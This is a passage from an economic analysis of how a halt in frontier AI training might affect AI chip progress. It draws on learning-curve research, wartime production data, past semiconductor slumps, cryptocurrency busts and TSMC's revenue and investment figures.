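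If Schmookler was right, chip companies would eventually do less work on accelerators and more on products for their remaining customers. Phone chips might improve almost as fast as before while data-centre chips fell behind. TSMC's separate processes for the two markets would make the shift in effort easier.

Mowery and Rosenberg's critique implies that other customers could take over only if they had money to spend on chips as well as a need for them. A commenter on RobertM's essay described a need for robotics hardware, but that need would support chip development only if robot makers could pay enough for the chips. Researchers outside the big AI companies would also have plenty of uses for cheap accelerators, but if they bought them only at clearance prices, their purchases would do little to fund the next generation of chips.

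A fall in price and a rise in demand can both increase the number of chips sold, but they affect chipmakers' finances differently. In the 1960s, sales to other buyers grew partly because circuits became cheaper to make, so a manufacturer could cut its price and still earn a profit. If AI companies stopped buying and Nvidia cut its prices to attract new buyers, it might sell the same number of chips for much less money.

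### The learning curve and Moore's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. Economists call this relationship the learning curve or Wright's law:

c = B × Z^(−w)

Here *c* is the cost of one unit, *Z* is cumulative output, *B* is a constant, and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

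Gordon Moore, a colleague of Noyce's at Fairchild, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Researchers who compare technologies use a more general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year however much anyone produces:

c = A × e^(−mt)

In this formula, *t* is time, *m* is the rate of decline, and *A* is the initial cost. A lost order slows progress under Wright's law, because cumulative output grows more slowly, but has no effect under Moore's law. Wright's law therefore fits demand-pull and Moore's law fits technology-push, although neither formula describes how the improvement comes about.

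Both laws fit the 1960s figures. Dividing the value of each year's shipments by the average price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output doubled between eleven and twelve times over those six years, and the price fell by about 23% per doubling. A fall of 40% a year describes the prices just as accurately. The price fell more slowly after 1965, which slightly favours the learning curve because output growth slowed too. The decline per doubling was about 22% before 1965 and 26% afterwards, so it changed less than the decline per year. However, seven yearly averages are too few to decide between the two laws.

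Taken at face value, the learning curve suggests that losing a large buyer does the most damage when few others are ready to buy. If the government had bought nothing before 1965 and other customers had bought what they did, manufacturers would have made only about 360,000 circuits by the end of 1964 instead of 2.8 million. With prices falling 23% for each doubling of cumulative output, a circuit would have cost about $40 instead of $18.50. If the government had instead bought as it did until the end of 1964 and then stopped, the price in 1968 would have been about $2.86 instead of $2.33. These are rough estimates, and both understate the price increase because other customers would have bought less at higher prices.

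### Why growing output hides the difference

The two laws become impossible to tell apart when output grows at a steady rate. Suppose that cumulative output grows at rate *g*:

Z = Z₀ × e^(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀) ÷ g. Putting that into Moore's law gives:

c = A × e^(−(m/g) × ln(Z/Z₀)) = A × (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. A product whose cost depended only on time would still produce a perfect learning curve. Conversely, if cost depended only on experience, and experience grew steadily, cost would fall by the same percentage every year.

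The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked it against data on 62 technologies, including transistors and memory chips. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of *w* were close to m/g. They also tested how well each law could have predicted costs by fitting it, for each past year, to only the earlier data and comparing its forecasts with the actual later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

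*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test by a group that again included Farmer, had much the same result. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

These tests give little guidance about a halt because, as Nagy and colleagues noted, annual production rarely fell much for any technology in their database. Moore's law could therefore hold very well while the industry grew and still fail badly once sales dropped. Epoch AI's trend for accelerators has the same limitation because it was measured during a boom.

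A simple example shows how much the two forecasts can differ. Suppose a product's output has doubled every year for a long time and its cost has fallen by 20% a year. Cumulative output is then twice the latest year's output and has also doubled every year. The table gives the fall in cost over the next three years.

| Annual output over the next three years | Fall in cost under Wright's law | Fall in cost under Moore's law |
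|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 49% | 49% |
| Stays at its latest level | 26% | 49% |
| Drops to half its latest level | 16% | 49% |
| Stops | 0% | 49% |

Under Wright's law, progress slows even if sales hold steady, because the same yearly output adds a smaller percentage to accumulated experience each year. A training-only halt could therefore slow progress without any fall in chip sales.

### The Second World War as a natural experiment

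A graph of cost against output has another weakness, because low prices also increase sales. Suppose that the cost and price of a chip fall by 26% a year for reasons unrelated to output. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.8%, which is within the range of estimates for memory chips, the falling price alone increases sales by about 72% a year. If demand also grows by 22% a year for other reasons, output slightly more than doubles each year. A researcher would then find that cost falls by about a quarter with each doubling of output, which would look like a strong learning effect even though experience has no effect on cost in this example.

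The economist William Nordhaus raised this objection to learning curves in 2014. To get around it, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production during the Second World War, when demand rose for reasons unrelated to cost. The armed forces ordered aircraft, ships and vehicles because they needed them in battle. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria for placing a contract. By March 1942 only three criteria remained, and price was not among them.

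Military orders also rose and fell much less smoothly than ordinary sales, which made it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. If current output had determined the cost, the labour per car should have risen again. Cumulative output fits better because it kept growing even as production slowed.

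Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 types of aircraft, ship and vehicle (some counted separately for each plant), including records from Ford's archives. The second gives the cost of 523 military products early and late in the war, partly from a formerly secret handbook in the US National Archives. The third contains ten indices of the prices that the War Department and its branches paid under contracts.

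They also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the records began. They estimated that American factories built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assumed that the earlier experience for each model equaled a fifth of its wartime production.

They then compared changes in cost with changes in experience:

Δ ln c = −a − b × Δ ln Z

In this equation *b* is the effect of experience, and *a* is the decline with time alone. If output grows steadily, Δ ln Z is almost constant and one can estimate only the total of the two effects. Wartime output varied enough for the researchers to estimate them separately. They also tested whether current output mattered after controlling for experience and time, and found hardly any effect.

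| Data | What it measures | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
| Branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

On average across the three sets, experience and time each account for about half of the decline. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), has the same conclusion. This is good evidence that production can lower costs and does not just respond to them.

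The exact split between experience and time is less certain. Changing the assumptions about pre-war experience often gave time a larger share, although Lafond and colleagues could not raise it above about 70% without implausible ones. In the contract-price data, experience had no measurable effect when the analysis allowed a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. The products also differed widely, so the average may not describe any one of them well.

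Earlier researchers studied single plants and ships in more detail, and some of their findings suggest the opposite. Lafond and colleagues cite Kazuhiro Mishina, who found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped growing when the plant cut its output, but they did not find this to be a general pattern in their own data. They also cite Peter Thompson's work on Liberty ships, the cargo vessels mass-produced during the war, where most of the apparent learning came from investment in better equipment. A halt would affect equipment and experience differently, since a chipmaker can cancel new equipment quickly but keeps the experience it already has.

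The war did not make manufacturing as a whole more efficient either. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that manufacturing productivity fell by 1.4% a year after 1941, counting both labour and capital. Factories could get better at building bombers while the economy lost efficiency in switching between products. Something similar may be true of the AI boom, which has drawn engineers and factory space towards accelerators. A halt would free some of them for other chips, so the rest of the chip industry might even benefit.

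### How far the wartime result applies to chips

Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing froze the main design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of nearly 7,000 aircraft, and later versions had only small changes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright's original work also considered better manufacturing of a fixed design and left out improvements from new designs. Much of the improvement in accelerators comes from replacing one design with another, so the wartime estimates apply most directly to the cost of making a chip already in production.

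For chips, a halt could also affect the half of the decline that comes with time. In the wartime data, this half covers everything that improved without experience of the particular product, such as better methods from elsewhere in the economy, which weren't funded by spending on any single weapon. But in the chip industry, much of the progress that seems to come with time comes from research that companies pay for out of sales. The total rate of cost decline is *a* + *b* × *g*, where *a* is the part that comes with time and *g* is the growth of experience. An AI halt would lower *g* first, but if companies responded by cutting research, *a* would fall too.

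Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, and they acknowledged that this could make both effects look larger than they were. Wartime research probably affected quality more than cost, because the military often wanted better weapons instead of cheaper ones. Chip researchers try to raise quality and lower cost, and either change improves price-performance.

### Learning in memory chips

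Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied learning in chip production. They used quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The data cover seven generations of chips, with capacities from about 4,000 bits to about 16 million.

Chipmakers learn mainly by improving yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow report that the defect rate can be as high as 90% early in a product's life and can later fall below 10%. If a silicon wafer has room for 100 chips and costs $1,000 to process, each good chip costs $100 at a 10% yield and about $11 at a 90% yield, with no change in design.

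Companies didn't publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that each company chose its output while taking its rivals' output as given, which leads to a simple relationship:

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity of demand)

They assumed that the elasticity was 1.8, meaning that sales rise by 1.8% when the price falls by 1%. A company with 20% of the market would then have a marginal cost of about 89% of the price. This cost allows for future savings from experience, because a company may sell cheaply at first to learn faster.

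Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience. The industry had long quoted 28%, which they traced to a government comparison of average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975. That comparison didn't control for other factors.

Their own estimates also show how hard it is to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Adding a time trend left the average learning rate almost unchanged at 18%, but it changed individual results a lot. The estimate fell from 18% to about 1% for the one-megabit chip and rose from 19% to about 32% for the four-megabit chip. These swings suggest that output and time moved together too closely to separate their effects within a single generation, so the average is more reliable than the estimate for any one generation.

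Companies also learned from each other, both at home and abroad. A company learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a competitor making one. But competitors together made so many more chips that they contributed more to a typical company's experience than its own production did. A fall in orders for one accelerator company could therefore slow learning at others, at least where their manufacturing is similar.

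The most important result for a halt is Irwin and Klenow's finding that experience with one generation of memory chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. If the same holds for accelerators, fewer orders would keep current chips more expensive than they would otherwise have been, but the lost production experience would do little harm to the next generation. A halt would slow the next generation's improvement mainly by leaving companies with less money for research and new factories.

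By contrast, *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data without power. If accelerators are more like EPROMs than DRAM in this respect, a halt would put later chips at a disadvantage even after funding returned.

Chipmakers' progress depends on how much they spend on learning as well as how much they produce. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that the learning curve for chips comes from deliberate work to improve yields and not automatically from volume. Some of what engineers learn is specific to the factory where they developed the process, and the company loses it when production moves. A chipmaker could therefore limit the damage from a halt by keeping its yield engineers at work, although they would have fewer wafers to learn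 from.

All of this research on memory is old. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a set of seminar slides, notes that there had been no rigorous evidence on learning in chips since Irwin and Klenow's paper, and that the industry had changed a great deal. The companies in Irwin and Klenow's data made memory chips to sell under their own names, whereas TSMC makes processors for many customers on the same production lines. Orders from phone makers could therefore keep improving TSMC's yields on a node that accelerators also use. Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would have much less other production to learn from.

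## The chip slumps of 2001, 2008–09 and 2022–23

The data used to test Moore's law and the learning curve include few falls in production, but chipmakers have lost much of their demand several times. Orders collapsed after the dot-com bubble burst, in the financial crisis of 2008, and in 2022, when companies that had stockpiled chips during the pandemic found they had too many. These slumps are the nearest thing to a test of a halt in frontier AI training, though none was much like one.

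### Sales, research and tools across the industry

Chip sales fell 32%, from $204 billion in 2000 (CIOL, *Chip sales continue four-month slide*, 2001) to $139 billion in 2001 (Vision Systems Design, *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*, 2002). Sales fell less in the later slumps, by 9% in 2009 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009*, 2010) and by 8.2% in 2023 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023*, 2024).

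Sales fell more sharply in the worst months than annual totals show. They were 42% lower in August 2001 than a year earlier (eWeek's *Semiconductor Sales Down* (2001)), and 28.6% lower in January 2009 (*Semiconductor sales down 28.6 pct in January* (2009)). But by December 2009 sales were 29% higher than in the previous December.

| | 2001 | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | −32% | −9% | −8% |
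| Research spending by chip companies | −10% | −10% | About flat (US companies) |
| Sales of chipmaking tools | −41% | −46%, after −31% in 2008 | −1%, or about −12% outside China |
| Newest node | Intel's 0.13-micron process arrived months early | TSMC's 40/45-nanometre processes grew from almost nothing to 9% of its wafer sales | TSMC's 3-nanometre process reached 15% of its wafer sales by the end of the year |
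| Prices | Processor prices fell | Memory makers had been selling below cost since 2008 | Micron's memory prices roughly halved |

Semiconductor Digest (2022) reports a finding by the market research firm IC Insights that worldwide research spending on chips had fallen in only four years since the 1980s: by 10% in 2001, 1% in 2002, 10% in 2009 and 1% in 2019. The 1% fall in 2019 came as chip sales dropped by 12%, more than in 2009 or 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2024 Factbook* (2024) puts research spending by US chip companies at $59.3 billion in 2023, about the same as the year before.

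Research spending fell as fast as sales in 2009, so the industry as a whole did not always protect it. This may be partly because weak companies failed. Qimonda, a German memory maker, filed for insolvency that January, and its research spending ended.

Toolmakers did much worse. Their sales fell by 41% in 2001 (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). They fell by 31% in 2008 (Silicon Semiconductor, *31% slide for equipment*) and by 46% in 2009 (Evertiq, *Sales of semiconductor manufacturing equipment declined 46% in 2009*, 2010), a total drop of 63% in two years. Chip sales fell by only about 11% over the same two years.

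Tool sales fell by only 1.3% in 2023, according to SEMI (2024), the toolmakers' trade association. Chinese purchases rose by 29% to $36.6 billion, partly because Chinese chipmakers were buying ahead of tighter export controls. Outside China, tool sales fell by about 12%.

### What Intel, TSMC and Micron cut

Company accounts show more clearly what managers chose to protect. The fiscal year of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, ends around the start of September.

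| Company and year | Sales | Research | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2001 | −21% | −3% | +10% |
| Intel, 2002 | +1% | +5% | −36% |
| TSMC, 2001 | −24% | +48% | −38% |
| Intel, 2009 | −7% | About flat | −13% |
| TSMC, 2009 | −11% | +1% | +42% |
| Intel, 2023 | −14% | −8% | +4% |
| TSMC, 2023 | −5% | +12% | −16% |
| Micron, fiscal 2023 | −49% | About flat | −41% |

TSMC's sales and research are in Taiwan dollars, as is its capital expenditure for 2001. The later capital figures are in US dollars.

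Research spending held up in nearly every row. Capital expenditure was far less predictable, and Intel even raised it in 2001, the industry's worst year. In Intel's *2001 Annual Report*, the chairman, Andrew Grove, and the chief executive, Craig Barrett, justified the increase by saying that "capacity wilts like lettuce", meaning that an industry with too many old factories can still be short of new ones. Intel spent most of the money on its 0.13-micron process and on switching from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers. It expected the larger wafers to yield 2.4 times as many chips each and to cut the cost of each chip by 30%.

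In 2002, by contrast, Intel spent about 2% less than planned on research and about 15% less than planned on factories and tools. In January it had planned to spend $4.1 billion and $5.5 billion respectively. Sales stayed flat, and according to its *2002 Annual Report* it spent $4.0 billion and $4.7 billion.

TSMC cut capital spending sooner because its factories had spare capacity sooner. TSMC's *2001 4th Quarter Results* slides (2002) show that it was using 105% of its rated capacity at the end of 2000 and 41% by the third quarter of 2001. TSMC's *Financial Statements as of December 31, 2001 and 2000* (2002) show that spending on plant and equipment fell from NT$90 billion to NT$56 billion, while research spending rose from NT$7.2 billion to NT$10.6 billion. Managers planned to cut capital expenditure by a further 25% in 2002.

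Customers still wanted TSMC's newest processes, however. TSMC expected to fill about 60% of its total capacity in early 2002, but 90% of its leading-edge capacity. The slump mostly reduced demand for older processes, so TSMC still had a good reason to develop the next node. An AI halt would probably weaken that reason by reducing demand mostly for the newest processes, because AI accelerators use advanced nodes and the most advanced packaging.

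TSMC almost stopped investing in early 2009, then changed course within months. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2010) gives capital expenditure of $166 million in the first quarter of 2009, $224 million in the second, $971 million in the third and $1,310 million in the fourth. Spending for the full year still rose 42%, although TSMC bought very little in the first half. Morris Chang, the company's founder, returned as chief executive in June. For 2010 he budgeted $4.8 billion, 94% of it for leading-edge processes (CENS's *TSMC Issues Bullish Biz Forecasts* (2010)).

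Other makers of logic chips did something similar on smaller budgets. They cut their spending on tools by 26% in 2009 and focused the rest on moving to the next node, according to a Gartner analyst in siliconindia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*. Intel had less reason than most to cut back, because PC processor shipments rose by 6% that year, according to an estimate cited in its *2009 Annual Report*. It kept to a plan to spend about $7 billion on factories for its 32-nanometre process.

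In 2023 Reuters reported that TSMC had asked suppliers to delay deliveries of high-end chipmaking tools because it was nervous about demand. TSMC dismissed the story as a market rumour, according to Tweakers, a Dutch technology site which relayed it. But Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the lithography company ASML, had already said that some orders for high-end tools were running late, though he expected the delay to be short. An analyst told Reuters that demand for AI chips was strong but too small to make up for weak sales of phones and laptops. Three years later AI is the larger business, so if a training halt reduced demand for AI chips, phones and laptops would have to make up for the lost sales.

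Intel's 2023 figures are the exception in the table. Intel was behind TSMC, short of cash and halfway through a building programme that governments had promised to subsidise, so it trimmed research spending and kept building.

The nodes that arrived during these slumps are weak evidence that demand doesn't matter, because companies had already paid for most of the research. The nodes that came a few years later are a better test. Intel followed its 0.13-micron process with new ones in 2003 and 2005, its usual pace. TSMC had planned its 28-nanometre process for early 2010 but didn't reach volume production until late 2011. Technical trouble is the more likely cause of the delay, since TSMC had already struggled with yields at 40 nanometres and had not cut research in 2009. Still, a flat research budget may have been too small, because each node cost more to develop than the last.

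### Why memory gets cheap in a slump and expensive afterwards

Memory prices fall further in a slump than most chip prices because one maker's chips can usually replace another's, so buyers take the cheapest. In addition, most of a memory chip's cost is the factory, which the owner has already paid for, so the owner gains by selling at any price that covers materials, power and wages, even if the company loses money overall.

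Slumps get worse because factories that memory makers ordered during the boom start production while customers are using up their stockpiles. For a few quarters, those customers buy fewer chips than they put into their own products.

A rough calculation shows how far prices may have to fall. Suppose new factories add 10% to supply while demand at the old price drops by 10%. The price has to fall until buyers take everything:

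new price ÷ old price = (0.9 ÷ 1.1)^(1/e)

Here *e* is the elasticity of demand. With the value of 1.8 that Irwin and Klenow assumed for DRAM, a price cut of 11% is enough. But phone and computer makers can't redesign their products within a few months to use more memory. If *e* is only 0.5 over that time, the price has to fall by 33%.

Micron's gross margin fell from about 45% to −9% in fiscal 2023. If its cost per chip had stayed the same, its prices must have roughly halved, although idle factories and write-downs of unsold stock also reduced the margin. Flash memory prices were still falling in the last quarter of that year, when Micron shipped over 40% more flash memory than in the previous quarter for only 19% more revenue, according to StorageNewsletter. The average price per bit therefore fell by roughly 15% in three months.

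Performance per dollar can therefore jump in a slump while the industry does less to improve it. Micron cut capital expenditure from $12.0 billion to $7.0 billion (Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) and the previous year's results). It also cut wafer starts by nearly 30% (Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023)). In September 2023, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts that prices had bottomed out and that supply cuts across the industry had created the conditions for them to rise (transcript in Statementdog's *美光科技 (MU) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

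He was right, and the later surge in AI demand made the rise much steeper. Memory makers that had cut investment during the slump could not quickly add capacity when orders returned. The same lag appeared on a larger scale in 2010, when worldwide tool sales rose by 148% as chipmakers all tried to rebuild at once (SEMI, 2011).

The overhang argument, in which chips are cheapest when a halt ends, leaves out this part of the cycle. If a long halt emptied the order books, memory and packaging companies would close or convert production lines. When the halt ended, every developer would want hardware within the same few months. Developers who had bought accelerators during the early glut, for inference or in the hope of training later, would have an advantage over those who had waited, who could face a shortage.

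### Two cryptocurrency busts

Cryptocurrency miners bought Nvidia's gaming cards in bulk to do the repetitive calculations that earn new coins. Nvidia quickly lost a large group of these customers when coin prices collapsed in 2018, and again in September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined with graphics cards, changed to a system that needs no mining.

Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier. In 2022 it fell by 57%, from $3.62 billion in the quarter that ended in April to $1.57 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Gamers were also buying less by then, and Nvidia said it couldn't work out how much of the fall came from cryptocurrency miners.

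Existing cards became cheaper immediately. Nvidia launched the RTX 3090 Ti at $1,999 in March 2022, and by September shops were selling it for about $1,100. The price drop alone raised the card's performance per dollar by about 80% in six months, which is more than a year's progress at Epoch AI's rate for data-centre chips.

Nvidia's release schedule for its top gaming cards hardly changed. It introduced new generations in May 2016, September 2018, September 2020, October 2022 and January 2025, 24 to 28 months apart. The glut did affect buyers of cheaper cards. Nvidia wanted shops to clear their old cards, and its cheapest desktop card of the 2022 generation, the RTX 4060, came out more than eight months after that generation's first card. The equivalent card of the 2020 generation came out about five months after the first.

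Nvidia also priced some new cards high enough that it could keep selling the old ones alongside them. The RTX 4080 cost $1,199, compared with $699 for the RTX 3080 two years earlier. It was roughly 50% faster, so at launch prices performance per dollar fell by about 13%. Few people had been able to buy a 3080 for $699 during the mining boom, so launch prices overstate the decline that most buyers saw. A glut of old accelerators could likewise delay the benefit of new ones, even after the new designs are finished.

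Nvidia increased its research spending despite both busts. Spending rose by 19% in the fiscal year after the first, although revenue fell by 7%, and by 39% in the fiscal year of the second, when revenue was flat. Miners were never its main customers, and in 2022 growing data-centre sales replaced the lost gaming revenue. An AI halt would reduce those data-centre sales, and gaming is now far too small to replace them.

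### Larger wafers and extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Two projects from the early 2010s help show which improvements companies give up when they doubt future demand, something budgets don't reveal. They are useful to compare because the same customers supported both and only one survived.

In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for pilot production on 450-millimetre wafers by 2012. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so a factory could make many more chips with each pass through its machines. But nearly every machine would need a new design, and toolmakers would have to pay for much of that work. They had done so for 300-millimetre wafers, just before the slump of 2001 cut their sales by two-fifths. They also expected to sell fewer machines if each one processed more silicon, and only a handful of chipmakers were large enough to buy the new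 machines.

The other project was extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer circuits by using light of a much shorter wavelength. ASML had been working on it for years and was well behind schedule when it asked its biggest customers for help in 2012. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research over five years. Intel promised €829 million of the research money, intending two-thirds of it for 450-millimetre tools and the rest for EUV.

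ASML nonetheless paused its 450-millimetre work in November 2013 because its customers had not decided when they would need the machines, and the project never recovered. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV in volume production in 2018 and 2019, and accelerators now depend on it.

Weak demand was probably one of several reasons why larger wafers and EUV had different outcomes. Larger wafers save money only if a factory is full, and Intel had so much spare capacity by January 2014 that it left a newly built factory in Arizona empty. EUV was useful at lower volumes too, because without it chipmakers had to print the finest layers in several passes, which became slower and more expensive with every node. In a halt, chipmakers would probably drop improvements that need high volume before those that any advanced chip needs. They might also be unable to rescue a struggling toolmaker as they did in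 2012, when sales of PCs and phones supplied the cash.

### Short slumps and halts without a known end

Chip companies kept spending in these slumps largely because they expected customers to return soon. Just after the worst of the dot-com slump, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast sales growth of 3.1% for 2002 and 23.2% for 2003 (Martell, *Global chip sales to recover in 2002*, 2002). In 2009 it expected sales to fall 21.3% that year and grow from 2010 (IEEE Spectrum, *Semicon Industry Group Sees Hope After 2009*, 2009). Sales actually fell by less than half that much. Forecasters got the details wrong, but they still expected people to want computers.

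Whether a factory is worth building depends heavily on when its owner expects demand to return. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and will earn $6 billion a year for six years once demand returns, and its owner discounts future money at 10% a year. Those earnings are worth $23.8 billion today if demand returns in one year, but $19.6 billion if it returns in three, which is less than the factory costs. If there is also a 50% chance that demand never returns, the earnings are worth only $11.9 billion even in the one-year case. The owner would do better to wait, and the factory would then open a year or more after the recovery began.

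A halt set to end after a year or so might resemble 2009, with a pause in factory orders and little effect on research. If the halt were open-ended, few companies would build for customers who might come back in five years or never. Research could continue for longer than construction, but managers would find it harder to justify designs for a market that the law had closed.

A full halt could also cut chip revenue by more than any of these slumps did. If AI data-centre chips bring in up to half of the industry's revenue, as Deloitte expected for 2026, losing most of that would be worse than the 32% fall of 2001. A training-only halt would remove much less revenue, perhaps no more than the industry lost in 2009 or 2023, depending on how much inference grew.

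The slumps were too short to show how long companies would protect research if sales stayed low. The dot-com slump lasted longest, and annual chip sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2004. By the second year of that slump, Intel had cut capital expenditure by more than a third but was still raising its research budget. However, its revenue had stopped falling by then, and it was still making a profit.

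## TSMC: whether phones and PCs could pay for the leading edge

During a long halt, progress in accelerators would depend heavily on TSMC. Before the AI boom, TSMC paid for new processes mostly with revenue from phone chips. It might have to do so again, although each new process now costs more to develop and equip.

### Phones come first on each node

Samsung made the processors in Apple's iPhones until 2013. TSMC won that business with its 20-nanometre process, and for the next decade an Apple phone chip was among the first products on every major node.

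| Node | First large phone chips | First Nvidia data-centre accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | Apple A8 (2014) | None |
| 16 nm | Apple A9 (2015), partly made by Samsung | P100 (2016) |
| 10 nm | Apple A11 (2017) | None |
| 7 nm | Apple A12 and Huawei Kirin 980 (2018) | A100 (2020) |
| 5 nm | Apple A14 and Huawei Kirin 9000 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
| 3 nm | Apple A17 Pro (2023) | Rubin (2026) |

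TSMC's customers at 2 nanometres are more mixed. When production began at the end of 2025, the company reported strong demand from both phone makers and data-centre customers.

Apple is a good first customer because it sells more than 200 million phones a year on a predictable schedule, and because phone chips are small. A new process leaves many defects on each wafer, and a small chip is more likely to escape them. In the simplest model of yield:

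share of working chips = e^(−A × D)

Here *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. If *D* is 0.5, about 61% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre work, but only 2% of accelerators with an area of 8 square centimetres do. Once engineers have brought *D* down to 0.1, about 90% of the phone chips and 45% of the accelerators work. In practice, Nvidia can sell more of its large chips than this because it can switch off the faulty parts. It still gains a lot by waiting until phone makers have paid for the early wafers, which have more defects.

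TSMC would still have customers to start a new node if AI orders disappeared, but it would lose the large later orders that repay much of the investment. Although the 3-nanometre node entered production at the end of 2022, TSMC did not expect the node's gross margin to reach the company average until 2026. According to 张's transcript of the call, TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target. It now plans four more 3-nanometre factories, mainly because of AI.

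### What TSMC would earn without AI customers

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 68% of it from high-performance computing and 21% from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The table compares this with the same quarter in 2025 and in 2020, the year TSMC launched its 5-nanometre node.

| Revenue, $ billion | Q3 2020 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
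|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5.6 (46%) | 9.9 (30%) | 9.8 (21%) |
| High-performance computing | 4.5 (37%) | 18.9 (57%) | 31.8 (68%) |
| Everything else | 2.1 (17%) | 4.3 (13%) | 5.1 (11%) |
| Total | 12.1 | 33.1 | 46.7 |

If TSMC lost all of its high-performance computing business, the remaining 32% of its revenue would be $14.95 billion a quarter, or about $60 billion a year. That is more than the whole company's revenue in 2020, which was $12.14 billion in the third quarter and about $45.5 billion over the year. TSMC launched one node and developed the next with those sales. But U.S. consumer prices have risen by roughly 25% since then, so the two amounts are similar in real terms.

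The $60 billion is a low estimate, because high-performance computing includes much more than AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* explains that the category also covers processors for PCs, games consoles and ordinary servers. TSMC doesn't publish separate figures for these. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of revenue in 2025. On sales of $122 billion, that is about $21 billion to $23 billion, less than a third of high-performance computing revenue.

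Accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue in late 2026 is harder to estimate. TSMC has forecast that accelerator revenue will grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would make it about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2026. But Wei said in October that growth might be faster, according to 聯合新聞網's *駁泡沫論 魏哲家：AI需求無降溫跡象*. If accelerators accounted for all the growth in high-performance computing revenue since 2025, their share would be about 42%, and everything else would bring in around $109 billion a year.

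That remainder would include some AI money. Wei said the accelerator forecast leaves out central processors (CPUs), because TSMC can't reliably tell which ones go into AI servers. Orders for AI-server CPUs and for the network chips in AI data centres would also fall in a full halt. A rough alternative is to assume that non-AI high-performance computing brings in about as much as the whole category did in 2020, or $18 billion a year. Adding this to the $60 billion gives $78 billion. The true figure could easily be higher, since TSMC has gained PC and server customers since then.

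TSMC would sell more under a training-only halt than in the $60 billion case, so that case is close to the worst that any halt could do to its sales, unless a wider recession also reduced demand for phones.

### Paying for research, factories and designs

From 2021 to 2025, TSMC spent $30 billion on research, or $6 billion a year on average, and $167 billion on factories and tools. Research spending has since risen to around $10 billion a year, judging by its share of current operating expenses. Customers other than AI companies could pay for that. It would take about a sixth of the $60 billion a year that TSMC would receive from them, which is high by TSMC's standards but possible.

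Phone and PC chip customers couldn't pay for the factories TSMC is building now. TSMC's 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion is as large as everything they spend at TSMC in a year. The company plans to spend 70% to 80% of that budget on advanced processes and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing and the masks used to print circuits.

On $60 billion of annual sales, TSMC would have roughly $30 billion a year to spend on factories and tools, about what it spent in 2024, when it was already expanding for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in about 62 cents of cash for every dollar of sales, after paying for research. At that rate, $60 billion of sales would bring in $37 billion. Keeping research at $10 billion, instead of shrinking it in line with sales, would reduce this to about $30 billion. The estimate is generous, because a company with half-empty factories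 would have higher costs per wafer and would probably have to cut prices.

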